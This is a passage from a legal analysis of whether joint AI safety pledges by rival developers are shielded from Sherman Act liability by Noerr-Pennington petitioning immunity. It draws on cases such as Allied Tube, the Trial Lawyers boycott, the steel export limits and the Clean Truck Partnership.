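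Finally, most of the states passed the escrow laws that the settlement called for, and part of the wholesalers' complaint was really about those laws. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress never enacts them, AI companies can't attribute the harm from a delayed product to a statute.

A lawyer for the AI companies could still argue that none of these differences affects the principle in *Bedell* that people who bargain with the government need protection from antitrust suits. But *Bedell* concerned settlements of litigation. Extending it to every deal between an industry and an official would make it easy to protect a cartel, because rivals who wanted to limit output would only need to find an official willing to accept their promise.

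### The steel export limits

Foreign steelmakers promised the US government that they would limit how much steel they sent to the United States. Judge McGowan (1974) explains in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* that steel imports had grown more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, and members of Congress introduced bills to impose quotas. The executive branch preferred voluntary limits because quotas might provoke retaliation from other countries and be difficult to end.

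The steelmakers had their own reason to cooperate. Judge John Danaher, who agreed with McGowan, wrote that the head of a Japanese economic mission came in March 1968 to discuss the steel trade with the particular aim of avoiding congressional limits. That aim closely matches the argument that self-regulation is a way to persuade officials not to legislate.

After talks from June to December 1968, Japanese and European steel producers' associations wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to keep shipments below set tonnages for three years. They sent new letters in 1972 covering the period through 1974. The limits for 1972 were about 6.5 million short tons from Japan and 8 million from Britain and the European Community, rising 2.5% in each of the next two years. The letters stated some assumptions, including that the United States would not restrict the producers' steel on its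 own and that the promises broke no American law.

Consumers Union sued the State Department and the steelmakers. Its original complaint alleged a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but it agreed to dismiss that claim with prejudice, so it could not bring the claim again. It then argued that the President had no authority to arrange the limits. The case is often useful in arguments about government-sponsored restraints, but the antitrust claim had been dismissed before either court ruled.

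In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Rogers* (Gesell, 1973), the trial court declared that the executive branch could not exempt the arrangements from the antitrust laws, "and such arrangements are not exempt". It also declared that the executive could negotiate with foreign steel companies as long as the results did not violate laws such as the Sherman Act, and that it did not have to use the procedures in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

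Judge Gesell said he could not decide whether the steelmakers had violated the Sherman Act. He nevertheless wrote that a flat agreement among foreign producers to limit a substantial amount of goods sold in the United States would violate it, and that the arrangements raised "very serious questions". In his view, official encouragement did not excuse a restraint. When the government cited *Parker v. Brown*, he replied that the exception in that case rested on an act of a legislature, and that the executive could not create exceptions to the laws it had to enforce. Under this reasoning, White House pledges lack the state-action defense that helped the tobacco companies in the Ninth and Sixth Circuits. Gesell did not discuss whether the steelmakers' letters were petitions.

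On appeal, Judges McGowan and Danaher vacated the declaration about antitrust exemption. Nothing showed that the executive had claimed to grant an exemption, so there had been no actual dispute, and the trial judge's other remarks about the Sherman Act had no legal force. The appeals court upheld the other declaration in a narrower form, holding that neither the Constitution nor the trade laws barred what the State Department had done. The court expressly took no view on the Sherman Act.

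Neither *Rogers* nor *Kissinger* is a precedent on whether such promises are legal. The courts left open whether the producers had agreed with one another, whether any agreement was unreasonable, and whether Noerr-Pennington immunity could protect it.

The appeals judges disagreed about what kind of promise this was, and their disagreement helps classify an AI pledge. McGowan read the letters as unenforceable statements of intent. The President had in effect told the steelmakers that he would not start limiting imports by law if they kept the volume tolerable, but he remained free to change his mind. Judge Harold Leventhal, dissenting, saw negotiated agreements with obligations on both sides. He reasoned that companies do not give up sales for nothing, and that the Japanese producers had accepted a lower limit for 1970 after exceeding their 1969 limit.

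Either view would be a problem for antitrust defendants. If the letters were only statements of intent, the government had restrained nothing and the producers had limited their own exports. Leventhal's version looks more like the tobacco bargain, but he thought the President had made the agreement without following the procedures Congress required. He still wanted any ruling against the executive to apply only to the future, to protect steelmakers who had relied on official assurances.

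Congress then settled the matter for these particular companies in section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 19*. The section protects people from federal and similar state antitrust liability for "negotiating, entering into, participating in, or implementing" a voluntary limit on steel exports to the United States. It applies only if the Secretary of State or his delegate requested the limit and the limit ended by 1 January 1975, two days before the Act became law.

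The Senate Finance Committee described the provision in a single sentence, as immunizing participants in the steel arrangement, and gave no reason there. The likely reason is that the appeal had erased a declaration against the steelmakers but given them no defense, so steel buyers who had not joined the Consumers Union suit could still have sought triple damages.

The statute protected not only negotiating with officials, which Noerr-Pennington immunity has the strongest claim to cover, but also entering into the arrangement and implementing it. Congress made an official request a condition of this protection, which suggests that it did not think the request alone was enough. The statute does not show that the steelmakers had no immunity before it passed, however, because Congress sometimes removes a risk without deciding how large it was.

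### When the government asks first

Companies often say that a pledge was the government's idea, but the steel opinions show that this can be hard to establish. Gesell wrote that the Secretary of State started the negotiations on the President's instructions, while McGowan wrote that the State Department entered the talks after the producers had shown interest.

Who spoke first probably matters less than what the companies said in reply. The states sued first in the tobacco dispute, and the companies' response still counted as petitioning because they were trying to get the states to drop their claims. If a company simply agrees to a request, it is harder to tell what the company wanted from the government.

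The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. If the companies jointly write back to ask the agency to narrow the pause, their letter is a petition. If each decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. But if they first agree with each other on the same pause and then tell the agency, the agency's request may help explain their motives, but it does not make their agreement a petition.

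A credible threat of regulation helps the companies' argument. McGowan observed that all Presidents warn industries that they will act, or ask for the power to act, if an industry does not voluntarily do what they want. Companies that make a promise after such a warning can point to the official decision they hoped to influence. They should keep evidence of the warning, since an official may later describe the conversation as a friendly meeting.

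### When the government is the buyer

Some courts have recognized a "commercial exception" to Noerr-Pennington immunity for dealings with a government that is acting as an ordinary customer. The First Circuit reasoned this way in *George R. Whitten, Jr., Inc. v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970), where a maker of swimming-pool equipment had allegedly worked to get its specifications into public bidding documents, which kept out competitors. The court held that trying to sell products to officials under competitive bidding laws was not the kind of political activity that *Noerr* protected.

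The Ninth Circuit rejected the commercial exception in *In re Airport Car Rental Antitrust Litigation* (1982), where large rental companies had allegedly persuaded public airports to adopt terms that shut out smaller rivals. In *Greenwood Utilities Commission v. Mississippi Power Co.* (1985), the Fifth Circuit also declined to withhold immunity merely because the government was doing business, since the government may make policy through its commercial dealings. *Pennington* gives these decisions some support because it protected lobbying of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a coal buyer.

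The Defense Department might, for example, plan to buy AI models only from developers that run certain safety tests, and several developers might jointly urge it to adopt a particular test. In the Ninth Circuit, the commercial nature of the purchase would not defeat their immunity. In the First Circuit, a competitor that failed the test could argue that the developers were not immune because they were just selling a product. The developers could try to distinguish *Whitten* by showing that the department was setting a safety policy and not merely choosing what to buy.

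The disagreement does not extend to collusion over the sale itself, which *Pennington* left unprotected. If the same developers agreed on a price for the department, or agreed not to offer it their newest models, they would be restraining competition among themselves, and calling the terms a pledge would not protect them.

### Bare promises, bargains and requests for law

A bare promise has a weak claim to immunity. The companies can argue that they hoped to make regulation seem less necessary, and *Noerr* protects publicity aimed at influencing government indirectly. But the railroads' campaign in that case concerned identifiable legislation. The September 2026 accord is close to a bare promise, and Trump said on the day he signed it that his government would not limit AI development, so the signers would find it hard to name a federal rule they were trying to prevent. Evidence that the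 White House had shelved a draft order in return for their signatures would considerably improve their position.

Such evidence would turn the pledge into a bargain, and the arguments for and against immunity would then be more evenly matched. The talks and the offer have a good claim to protection, especially in the circuits that decided the tobacco cases. The promised conduct has a weaker claim, but it gets stronger as the government's side of the bargain becomes more definite. If an agency ended an enforcement case through a court-approved settlement, the companies could rely heavily on *Bedell*. If a senator merely seemed less interested in a bill, their position would be much closer to that of the steelmakers, which no court resolved. In both cases, a court could reasonably protect the negotiations and still examine a joint delay as private conduct.

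When companies promise something and also ask for a law, the request is clearly protected, but that protection does not extend to the promise. The Third Circuit wrote that private parties cannot immunize an anticompetitive agreement merely by asking for legislative approval afterwards. *Allied Tube* also makes it difficult to defend a restraint as a sincere way of getting the law passed.

Suppose five developers agree on 1 March to withhold their most capable models until Congress requires licenses for them, and a licensing law takes effect on 1 September. The law can account for a customer's losses from September onward, but not for those in the previous six months. The developers would be much safer if they promised only to support the bill and obey it once it passed, because that promise would not keep any model off the market in the meantime.

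## Whether the government or the firms cause the harm

When rivals have lobbied the government and a customer or competitor has lost money, a court must determine whose act caused the loss. The rivals are immune if the loss was caused by a government act they asked for, such as a statute, an agency rule or a permit denial. They generally are not immune if they caused it by limiting competition themselves, even if they did so in the hope of getting a law passed. One dispute can include both kinds of loss, so a plaintiff may recover losses from one month but not the next.

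The Supreme Court gave the leading statement of the test in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Justice William Brennan wrote that immunity depends on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint. Companies that urge valid government action have absolute immunity for the restraint the government then imposes. A restraint that comes directly from private action is protected only if it is "incidental" to a valid effort to influence government, as the truckers' loss of goodwill was in *Noerr*. Whether an effort is valid depends on its context and nature, and most of the disagreement in *Allied Tube* was about what those words mean.

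### Steel conduit and a packed meeting

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 nearly all of it was steel, and Allied Tube was the country's largest producer. Indian Head had just begun to sell plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But there was some scientific basis for fearing that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires.

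Indian Head needed its product included in the National Electrical Code to sell it widely. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members from industry, labor, insurance, government and other fields, published the code and revised it every three years. Many state and local governments adopted it as law with little or no change. The code also affected sales apart from its legal force, because testing laboratories normally would not list products that failed to meet it, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors would not accept them.

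One of the association's professional panels approved plastic conduit, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied and other steel interests agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a national sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke about the proposal. The proposal lost 394 to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

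Indian Head sued under Section 1, and the jury applied the rule of reason. It found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but that Allied had still subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, or $11.4 million after trebling. The award covered only the harm the exclusion caused "of its own force in the marketplace", for example where plastic conduit was legal but buyers avoided it because the code had not approved it. Indian Head recovered nothing for sales it lost because governments had adopted the code.

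The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought the association was "akin to a legislature". The appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two.

### Why the code's authors were not a legislature

Allied argued that governments copied the code so reliably that a vote on the code was in practice a vote on the law. This argument had some factual support. Justice Byron White noted in his dissent that 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes.

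Brennan answered that no government had given the association any official authority, however much influence it had in practice. Its voting members included people who would profit from restraining trade. Courts can presume that a government acts in the public interest, but they presume that a private party acts mainly for itself. Each government that copied the code made its own decision and answered to voters for it. The people who voted at the association's annual meeting were "unaccountable to the public", and their decision affected buyers separately from any government's adoption of the code.

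The signers of the September 2026 accord plan to develop standards together. Under this part of the decision, their meetings would not count as a legislature even if federal agencies routinely copied those standards. The President's signature does not change this, since no reported term gives the companies official power to make rules for the industry.

Allied also argued that the harm in the market was incidental to its attempt to influence legislation. Brennan conceded that Allied really did want governments to adopt a code without plastic, that most of the market effect was incidental to that aim, and that *Noerr* had protected an indirect approach to government. But he refused to protect every joint effort that companies genuinely intend to influence government. Otherwise competitors could fix a price because they wanted to propose it to a rate-setting agency, or cut output together "to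 dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". He added that bribery may sometimes be the most effective way to influence an official, but the Court had never suggested protecting it.

Allied had packed a vote inside a commercial organization, whereas the railroads in *Noerr* had argued their case in public politics. Because the association's members included makers, distributors and buyers of conduit, an agreement to leave plastic conduit out of the code was partly an agreement not to trade in it. Brennan therefore treated the packed vote as commercial activity with a political impact, a kind of conduct the antitrust laws had long regulated.

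He admitted that the case was "close to the line" and kept the holding narrow. The holding applies at least where a company with an economic interest exercises decision-making authority over a product standard in a private association of market participants. Such a company can still lobby governments directly or run a publicity campaign with full immunity. It can also present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan standards body.

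White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought Allied had an even stronger claim to immunity than the railroads because the code was in effect draft legislation. He complained that the majority kept repeating "context and nature" without telling lower courts what it meant. More than 400 private organizations wrote codes and standards, and the people who understood the products best mostly worked for companies that made or sold them. A manufacturer that honestly and successfully argued against a dangerous product would harm its rival as much as Allied had, and might face the same lawsuit.

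Brennan replied that the holding did not cover mere persuasion. He also pointed out that White had no good way to deny immunity to price fixers who sincerely wanted a law. White would have relied on the sham exception, which covers only people who do not really want the government action they request. Brennan had the better answer on price fixing, although White was right that the test is vague. White's concern about expertise also applies to AI, where many of the people who know how to test the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

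The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel makers had delayed approval by packing the vote, and Indian Head's lawsuit was about its losses from that delay.

### Lawyers who refused cases until the city paid more

Two years later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court considered competitors who had withheld their services to get a law passed. The District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers took most of these appointments and earned almost all their income from them. A bill to raise the rates to at least $35 had failed despite apparently uniform support.

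In August 1983 the mayor told the lawyers' association that he sympathized but had no money to raise their fees. About 100 lawyers then agreed to accept no new cases after 6 September unless legislation increased the fees, and about 90% of the regulars stopped on that date. Within ten days, senior figures in the criminal justice system believed the system was close to collapse. The lawyers accepted an offer of $35 an hour on 19 September, and the city council unanimously passed the increase the next day.

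The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the association and found that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. The lawyers argued that they had been petitioning for legislation, but all nine justices rejected that defense. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that in *Noerr* the alleged restraint was the intended consequence of public action, since the railroads wanted a law limiting trucking, whereas the lawyers used their boycott to get public action. The boycott would have had "precisely the same anticompetitive consequences" while it lasted even if the council had passed nothing.

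That comparison gives a practical test. If the plaintiff would have suffered the same loss had the government done nothing, the companies' own restraint caused it. The companies imposed the restraint because they sincerely wanted a law, but that motive does not make it an act of government.

The lawyers' good intentions did not help them either. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that the increase improved legal representation, and that the fees would not have risen without the boycott. But it declined to weigh the social value of an agreement on price.

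The association's lobbying and publicity, including explaining the boycott, remained fully protected. The lawyers could tell the council that the fees were too low and tell reporters why they were angry, but they could not jointly refuse to work until the council agreed to raise the fees.

The Court also rejected a compromise that would have treated the boycott's political message as a reason to make the Commission prove the lawyers had market power. Every boycott carries a message to its target, so this exception would have covered a great many boycotts. Three justices dissented from that part of the decision, but they did not think *Noerr* protected the boycott.

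### When the boycott works

An AI company might try to distinguish the trial lawyers' case on the ground that the lawyers sold their services to the government. The First Circuit's *Sandy River Nursing Care v. Aetna Casualty* (1993) makes that argument difficult. Maine employers alleged that insurers had jointly refused to sell workers' compensation coverage to force the legislature to allow higher rates. A 1985 law had cut the rates by at least 8% and frozen them until 1987. By autumn 1987, virtually all the insurers were preparing to leave the state. The governor called a special session, and the legislature removed the limits.

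The First Circuit held that the alleged boycott was a per se violation of Section 1, whether the boycotted customer was a government or a private business. But the employers sued only over the higher premiums they paid after the new law, and they lost because the insurers had state-action immunity for those premiums, which the state had authorized and a state official reviewed. The employers argued that the legislature had acted under coercion. The court considered this irrelevant because the immunity depends on who imposed the restraint, not why.

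The employers reasonably objected that this rule punishes only boycotts that fail. The judges answered that boycotters remain liable for the harm they do in the market during the boycott, whether or not they get the law they want. That answer would have helped employers who had sued over scarce or expensive insurance before the law changed. It does not fully remove the incentive to boycott, because boycotters may gain more from years of favorable legislation than they lose from a few months of liability.

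In a California case, sixty households that lost their homes in the January 2025 wildfires allege that insurers jointly refused to issue or renew fire policies, forcing homeowners into a costlier plan with narrower coverage. The insurers argued that any such conspiracy was meant to pressure the state's insurance commissioner into allowing higher rates. The Justice Department said this argument was wrong in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed on 1 May 2026. It took no position on whether the allegations were true, but said the homeowners' losses came from the alleged boycott and not from any past or future government action.

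Judge Samantha Jessner also rejected the insurers' argument and let the claim proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets wildfire insurance collusion claims proceed against major carriers*. A State Farm spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the ruling did not "address the accuracy of the allegations". The case arises under California law and is at an early stage, so it does not bind a federal court, but it suggests how the Justice Department might respond if AI companies defended a joint slowdown as a way to press Congress.

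### When officials enforce a private code

In the Ninth Circuit's *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1994), a company also used a private code against a competitor but kept its immunity. Joor made underground steel tanks for hazardous liquids. Sessions repaired leaking tanks by coating the inside with epoxy, which saved customers the cost of digging them up. In most places where Sessions worked, it needed a permit from the local fire marshal or fire chief.

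The Western Fire Chiefs Association published a model fire code. Its voting members were fire chiefs and other public employees, but people from industry could sit on the subcommittees that drafted revisions. Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for the flammable liquids subcommittee. He told the other members that lining was unsafe and that the association might be liable for approving it, because the process would void a tank's safety certification. The trial judge later found that he had knowingly made false statements. The subcommittee unanimously proposed requiring owners to remove leaking tanks from the ground, which in effect would ban lining, and the association adopted the change.

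Robbins had meanwhile written to fire officials and customer groups about the coming rule. Officials in many places began refusing permits, and Sessions lost much of its business. The trial judge applied *Allied Tube* and held Joor liable. The appeals court reversed 2–1.

The cases differed in the losses each plaintiff proved. Indian Head won damages for losses caused by private buyers' decisions, while Sessions proved only that officials denied it permits. Sessions found no customer in a place that still allowed lining who had turned it away because of the code. The Ninth Circuit held that Joor was immune from liability for harm that officials imposed, regardless of how it had persuaded them.

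The judges gave two reasons for not asking whether Robbins's false statements had caused the permit denials. Courts would have to determine what had influenced officials' decisions, which *Noerr* and later cases discourage. That inquiry would also make the immunity almost meaningless, because the immunity would protect companies only when their petitioning had failed. Judge Jack Tanner dissented in a short paragraph, saying the trial judge had applied *Allied Tube* correctly.

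The ruling protects much bad behavior, but only from liability for harm caused by the government's actions. False statements made directly to a court or an agency deciding a case can raise a separate problem under *California Motor Transport*. If Robbins's letters had led customers to cancel jobs that were still legal, Sessions could have relied on *Allied Tube* to seek damages for those losses.

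The Ninth Circuit cited Elhauge's *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (1992) for the idea that disinterested officials are accountable to the people their decisions hurt, while private companies acting together are not. Elhauge argues that focusing on the process behind a restraint explains every Supreme Court decision on petitioning immunity. This focus helps with the vagueness White complained about. For an AI pledge, the question is who decides whether a model may be sold and whether that person profits from keeping it off the market.

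### A law the companies asked for delays a rival

Suppose five large AI developers persuade Congress to require 90 days of government testing before anyone releases a very powerful model. A smaller rival had planned to release one in March and now has to wait until June. The five developers are almost certainly immune from liability for the rival's lost sales, even if they wanted the law mainly to slow the rival down, because the delay came entirely from the law.

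The developers' claim to immunity would be weakest if a statute let them decide which models could be released. It might, for example, forbid the release of any powerful model until a council of existing developers approved it. Such a council would have official authority, which the private association that wrote the electrical code in *Allied Tube* lacked, but its members would have the same financial interest in excluding competitors. *Allied Tube* does not settle whether the developers would be immune in that situation. Developers who want to keep their immunity should ask Congress to give the decision to a government office.

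### An agency adopts their standard

In the second example, the five developers jointly write a safety test and publish it on 1 January. On 1 July a federal agency makes the test compulsory for AI models sold to hospitals. The rival's model fails it. The rival loses $8 million in hospital sales before July and another $30 million in the six months after.

The developers are probably immune from liability for the $30 million because the agency's rule kept the model out of hospitals. They are not immune for the $8 million if hospitals stopped buying because of the developers' own standard. If the rival also proves that the standard unreasonably restrained trade, it could recover triple the $8 million, or $24 million.

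The hardest part would be dividing the losses by cause. A hospital that rejects the model in June may be following the developers' standard, or it may be preparing for a rule it expects in July. The developers would attribute the second kind of loss to the government, although no rule was yet in force. *Sessions* partly supports them because it treated permit denials as government action even in places that had not formally enacted the code. But fire officials there had refused permits, whereas the agency in this example had not yet stopped anyone from buying the model.

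### Only buyers follow the standard

If no agency adopts the test but cloud companies and large corporate customers refuse any model that fails it, the five developers that signed the pledge are unlikely to be immune. They set the standard and private buyers enforced it, much as in *Allied Tube*. A developer that never signed can sue over sales it lost this way. The signers cannot defend themselves by showing that they hoped an agency would eventually adopt the test.

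AI developers might still win the case. Standards can help buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves, and most lower courts have applied the rule of reason to them. In a dispute over law-school accreditation, the Justice Department argued that the trial court should have applied the rule of reason to a school's claim that it suffered "stigma". The accreditor, the American Bar Association, nevertheless won the appeal. The developers would have a stronger case if independent experts wrote the test and had real safeguards against biased voting.

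The rival's argument against immunity is weakest on whether the developers controlled the decision. If they only presented evidence to independent experts, the narrow holding of *Allied Tube* would not cover them. The rival would also have to prove that it lost sales because of the standard. In Lincoln Memorial University's suit over veterinary accreditation, the Justice Department warned that accreditors could not "erect anticompetitive hurdles" (dvm360, *US Department of Justice files statement of interest in LMU lawsuit*, 2025). According to dvm360 (2026), the court dismissed the case in September 2026 because the university's injury was speculative, and did not decide whether the government's concerns about self-regulation were right.

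### The companies hold back models until Congress acts

Five developers who agree to withhold their newest models until Congress passes a licensing law are probably not immune from antitrust liability for the delay before the law takes effect. As in *Trial Lawyers* and *Sandy River*, the companies would be restraining trade to get legislation, and customers would go without the new models whether or not Congress ever voted.

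The companies' best argument is that, unlike the lawyers and insurers who wanted more money, they would be asking for limits on themselves and giving up revenue while they waited. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected the nonviolent parts of a civil rights boycott of white merchants. But those boycotters were customers who sought equal treatment and did not stand to profit from weaker competition. AI developers sell competing products. Each saves money if it can delay an expensive launch without losing customers to the others, and a licensing law might keep new competitors out. The safety motive might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, but it is unlikely to persuade the court to treat the delay as a petition.

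The plaintiff would probably have more trouble proving the facts than overcoming the immunity. It would have to show that the companies agreed to wait and that at least one of them would otherwise have released its model sooner. A developer whose model had failed its own safety tests could answer that it would have held the model back anyway.

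## Where announcing a pledge ends and carrying it out begins

The date on which AI companies announce a pledge is a poor guide to which of their actions Noerr-Pennington protects. A letter asking a senator for a law is a petition whether the companies send it before or after the announcement. Rivals can also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to hold back AI models, even if none has yet done so and customers have lost nothing, because the agreement itself is the offense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that a conspiracy to fix prices is illegal even without proof that anyone took a step to carry it out.

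It is more useful to ask whether each act urges an official to do something or binds a rival to reduce or delay its sales than to ask whether it announces the pledge or carries it out. Implementation matters most in private suits, because a customer seeking damages must prove an injury and usually suffers none until a company changes what it sells, whereas the Justice Department can sue before then.

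### One pledge, from first draft to withheld release

Three hypothetical AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, prepare a joint pledge in 2027. They ask Congress to pay for a federal testing office. They promise to test whether each new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and to share the results with one another. Under their last promise, the release rule, if one company's model fails, the other two will not release a comparable model until all three understand why.

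| Date | What the companies do | Protected | Doubtful or unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Their lawyers exchange a draft | Planning the request to Congress | Agreeing on the release rule |
| 3 February | They meet Commerce Department officials | Arguing for the testing office and against stricter rules | Telling one another their launch dates |
| 24 February | They sign and announce the pledge | The request and the publicity for it | The release rule, now a finished agreement |
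| 12 April | Alder reports a failed test to officials and to its rivals | The report to officials, especially if it asks them to act | The copies to Birch and Cedar |
| 3 May | Birch withholds a model that passed its own tests | Explaining the decision to Congress and the public | The delay |

Rivals can't lobby together without first agreeing on what to say, so the immunity has to cover the lawyers' work on the request. It covers their work on the release rule much less securely. The companies could reasonably argue that the rule is an offer they were preparing for the government, as long as nobody follows it before officials have accepted it. If Birch moves a launch in late January to fit the draft, the companies have started carrying out a private agreement that no official has seen.

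At the February meeting, Birch's chief executive says that a compulsory waiting period would ruin a launch planned for 3 May. An official considering such a rule would want to know this, so the remark is part of the petition, but it also gives Alder and Cedar a competitor's launch date. A court would probably protect the argument to the official, but the plaintiff could still offer the remark as evidence of what the companies knew about each other's plans, which *Pennington* allows in some circumstances. If the executives keep comparing dates in the corridor after the officials have left, that conversation is not part of a petition.

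The immunity protects the request that the companies sign on 24 February and the press conference supporting it. Suppose a fourth developer, Dogwood, loses a few customers because the signers' publicity made it look careless. That loss resembles the truckers' loss of goodwill in *Noerr*, and Dogwood probably can't recover damages for it. The release rule is different, because three competitors have now agreed on when they will sell their products. No customer has lost anything yet, so a suit for damages would fail, but the Justice Department could in principle challenge the agreement that afternoon.

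In April, Alder's model fails, and Alder sends copies of the results to Birch and Cedar. Alder is not asking the government for anything by doing so, which makes this implementation, and whether it is lawful depends largely on what the copies contain. Instructions for reproducing the dangerous answers would help the other two companies check their own models. A note that Alder will not launch before August would mainly let them know that they have one fewer competitor for the summer.

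Birch's model has passed, but Birch cancels the May launch because of the release rule and waits eleven weeks, until 19 July. A drug company that had planned to move its research to the new model spends those weeks paying for a slower one. The drug company would have lost the same eleven weeks if Congress and the Commerce Department had ignored the pledge, so under *Trial Lawyers* the restraint is the pledging companies' own. Birch is free to tell Congress and the newspapers why it is waiting, but its explanation does not protect the delay.

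Either of two changes to the facts would help Birch. First, Birch might use Alder's instructions to retest its model, find the same flaw and decide for itself to wait. The drug company would then have trouble proving that the agreement caused the delay, although the release rule would make Birch's account harder to believe. Second, Congress might have given the Commerce Department power to halt a release, and the department might use that power on 24 May. The companies would then have caused only the first three weeks of the delay, and the government the last eight.

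### The carmakers and smog

Rival companies have made promises to American officials about their own products before, and antitrust enforcers have investigated several of these promises. Four of the disputes help to test the line between announcing a pledge and carrying it out, but none produced a court holding on Noerr-Pennington immunity. The smog case ended in a settlement that a judge approved. The Justice Department dealt with a drug-price pledge and a car-emissions deal without going to court, and the only ruling so far on the truck makers' agreement rests on a different law.

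From the mid-1950s, American carmakers ran a joint program to develop smog-reducing devices and shared the patents. They told worried officials in Los Angeles that the industry was working on the problem together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (Curtis, 1970) lists the defendants as the carmakers' trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, all charged with conspiring in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The government argued that the companies had used their cooperation to avoid competing, both in inventing the devices and in choosing when to install them. A carmaker has little reason to install a device in 1966 if it knows its rivals will wait until 1967.

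The companies settled later that year, before any trial. The decree, as published by the Justice Department, forbids them to agree "to delay installation of Devices" or otherwise restrain one another's decisions about dates. It also forbids them to agree "not to file individual statements" with the agencies that set emission and safety standards. They may still do lawful joint research. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarizes the decree as also forbidding the companies to share confidential emission technology or conspire to present a united front to regulators.

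The decree is weak evidence that joint statements to regulators lack immunity, because the carmakers accepted its ban on a united front in a settlement and no judge had to decide whether such statements were immune. The ban looks inconsistent with *Noerr*, which lets rivals approach officials together, but companies can agree in a settlement to restrictions that a court could not have imposed after a trial.

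The clause about individual statements is more instructive because it concerns an agreement to keep quiet. Suppose one carmaker could install a device a year before the others. If all of them tell the regulator that the later date is the earliest possible, they are at least addressing the government. If they also agree that nobody will file a separate statement saying otherwise, they keep the regulator from learning what competition would have revealed. AI developers could do the same by agreeing not to disclose their own tests for some danger, then telling Congress that no reliable test exists. *Noerr* protects much misleading joint advocacy, but rivals who promise each other not to speak are not, by that promise, asking the government for anything.

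New York City objected to the settlement, but the judgment stood after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of New York v. United States* (1970). The carmakers still faced private plaintiffs. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they argued that the court could only stop the threatened conduct, which the decree had already stopped. The court replied that the Clayton Act clearly lets private parties seek an injunction against threatened loss or damage. The government and the companies later agreed not to renew the decree. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the court withdrew its approval of that agreement in November 1981 because the parties had not followed the procedures Congress requires for antitrust settlements. It modified the decree the following year.

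### Drug prices in 1993 and car emissions in 2019

In 1993 the Clinton administration was pressing drug companies over their prices. The companies' trade association asked the Justice Department to review a plan under which members would keep their average price increases within general inflation. Several companies had already promised this individually, which Section 1 does not forbid. The Department refused to approve the joint version because it would have been an agreement among competitors about price. The Supreme Court had held in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that the per se rule applies to maximum prices too, even though a ceiling on increases sounds harmless to buyers.

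The companies had asked before they acted, so there was no conduct to punish. In a business review, as this procedure is called, the Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue. The refusal therefore was not a ruling on the immunity. The companies could still jointly argue to Congress that price controls were unnecessary, but they risked a lawsuit if they backed that argument with a joint limit on their own prices.

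The car-emissions deal came closer to implementation. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a framework with California to meet tighter emission standards nationwide than the first Trump administration was proposing. The next month the Justice Department began investigating whether the four had made an agreement with one another. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case.

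The companies had an obvious petitioning argument, since they had been negotiating with a regulator about the rules it would apply to them, but no court considered it. The Department may have ended its inquiry because it found no agreement among the companies, thought they had a good defense, or wanted its lawyers to work on other matters. In August 2020 California completed separate agreements with each of the four and with Volvo, so each carmaker could argue that it had made a promise to the state but not to its competitors. Alder, Birch and Cedar lack that argument because they signed a single document that makes each company's releases depend on the others' tests.

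### The Clean Truck Partnership

The nearest precedent for an AI pledge is the Clean Truck Partnership, which truck and engine makers and the California Air Resources Board announced on 6 July 2023. California may enforce its own vehicle emission standards only if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. The board had adopted several strict rules for heavy trucks, which manufacturers complained were too hard to meet and came too soon. Their trade association sued the board in 2022, then dropped the case when the EPA took up the question of timing.

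The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025) describes how the board opened talks with truck manufacturers in the fall of 2022, partly because it expected more lawsuits. After nine months of negotiation, the board agreed to make several of the changes the industry wanted. In return, the manufacturers agreed to meet the listed rules in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or the board's authority. They also promised not to challenge the rules in court or file briefs supporting anyone else who did. One listed rule, for which the board never obtained a waiver, required every new medium or heavy truck sold in the state from model year 2036 to produce no emissions.

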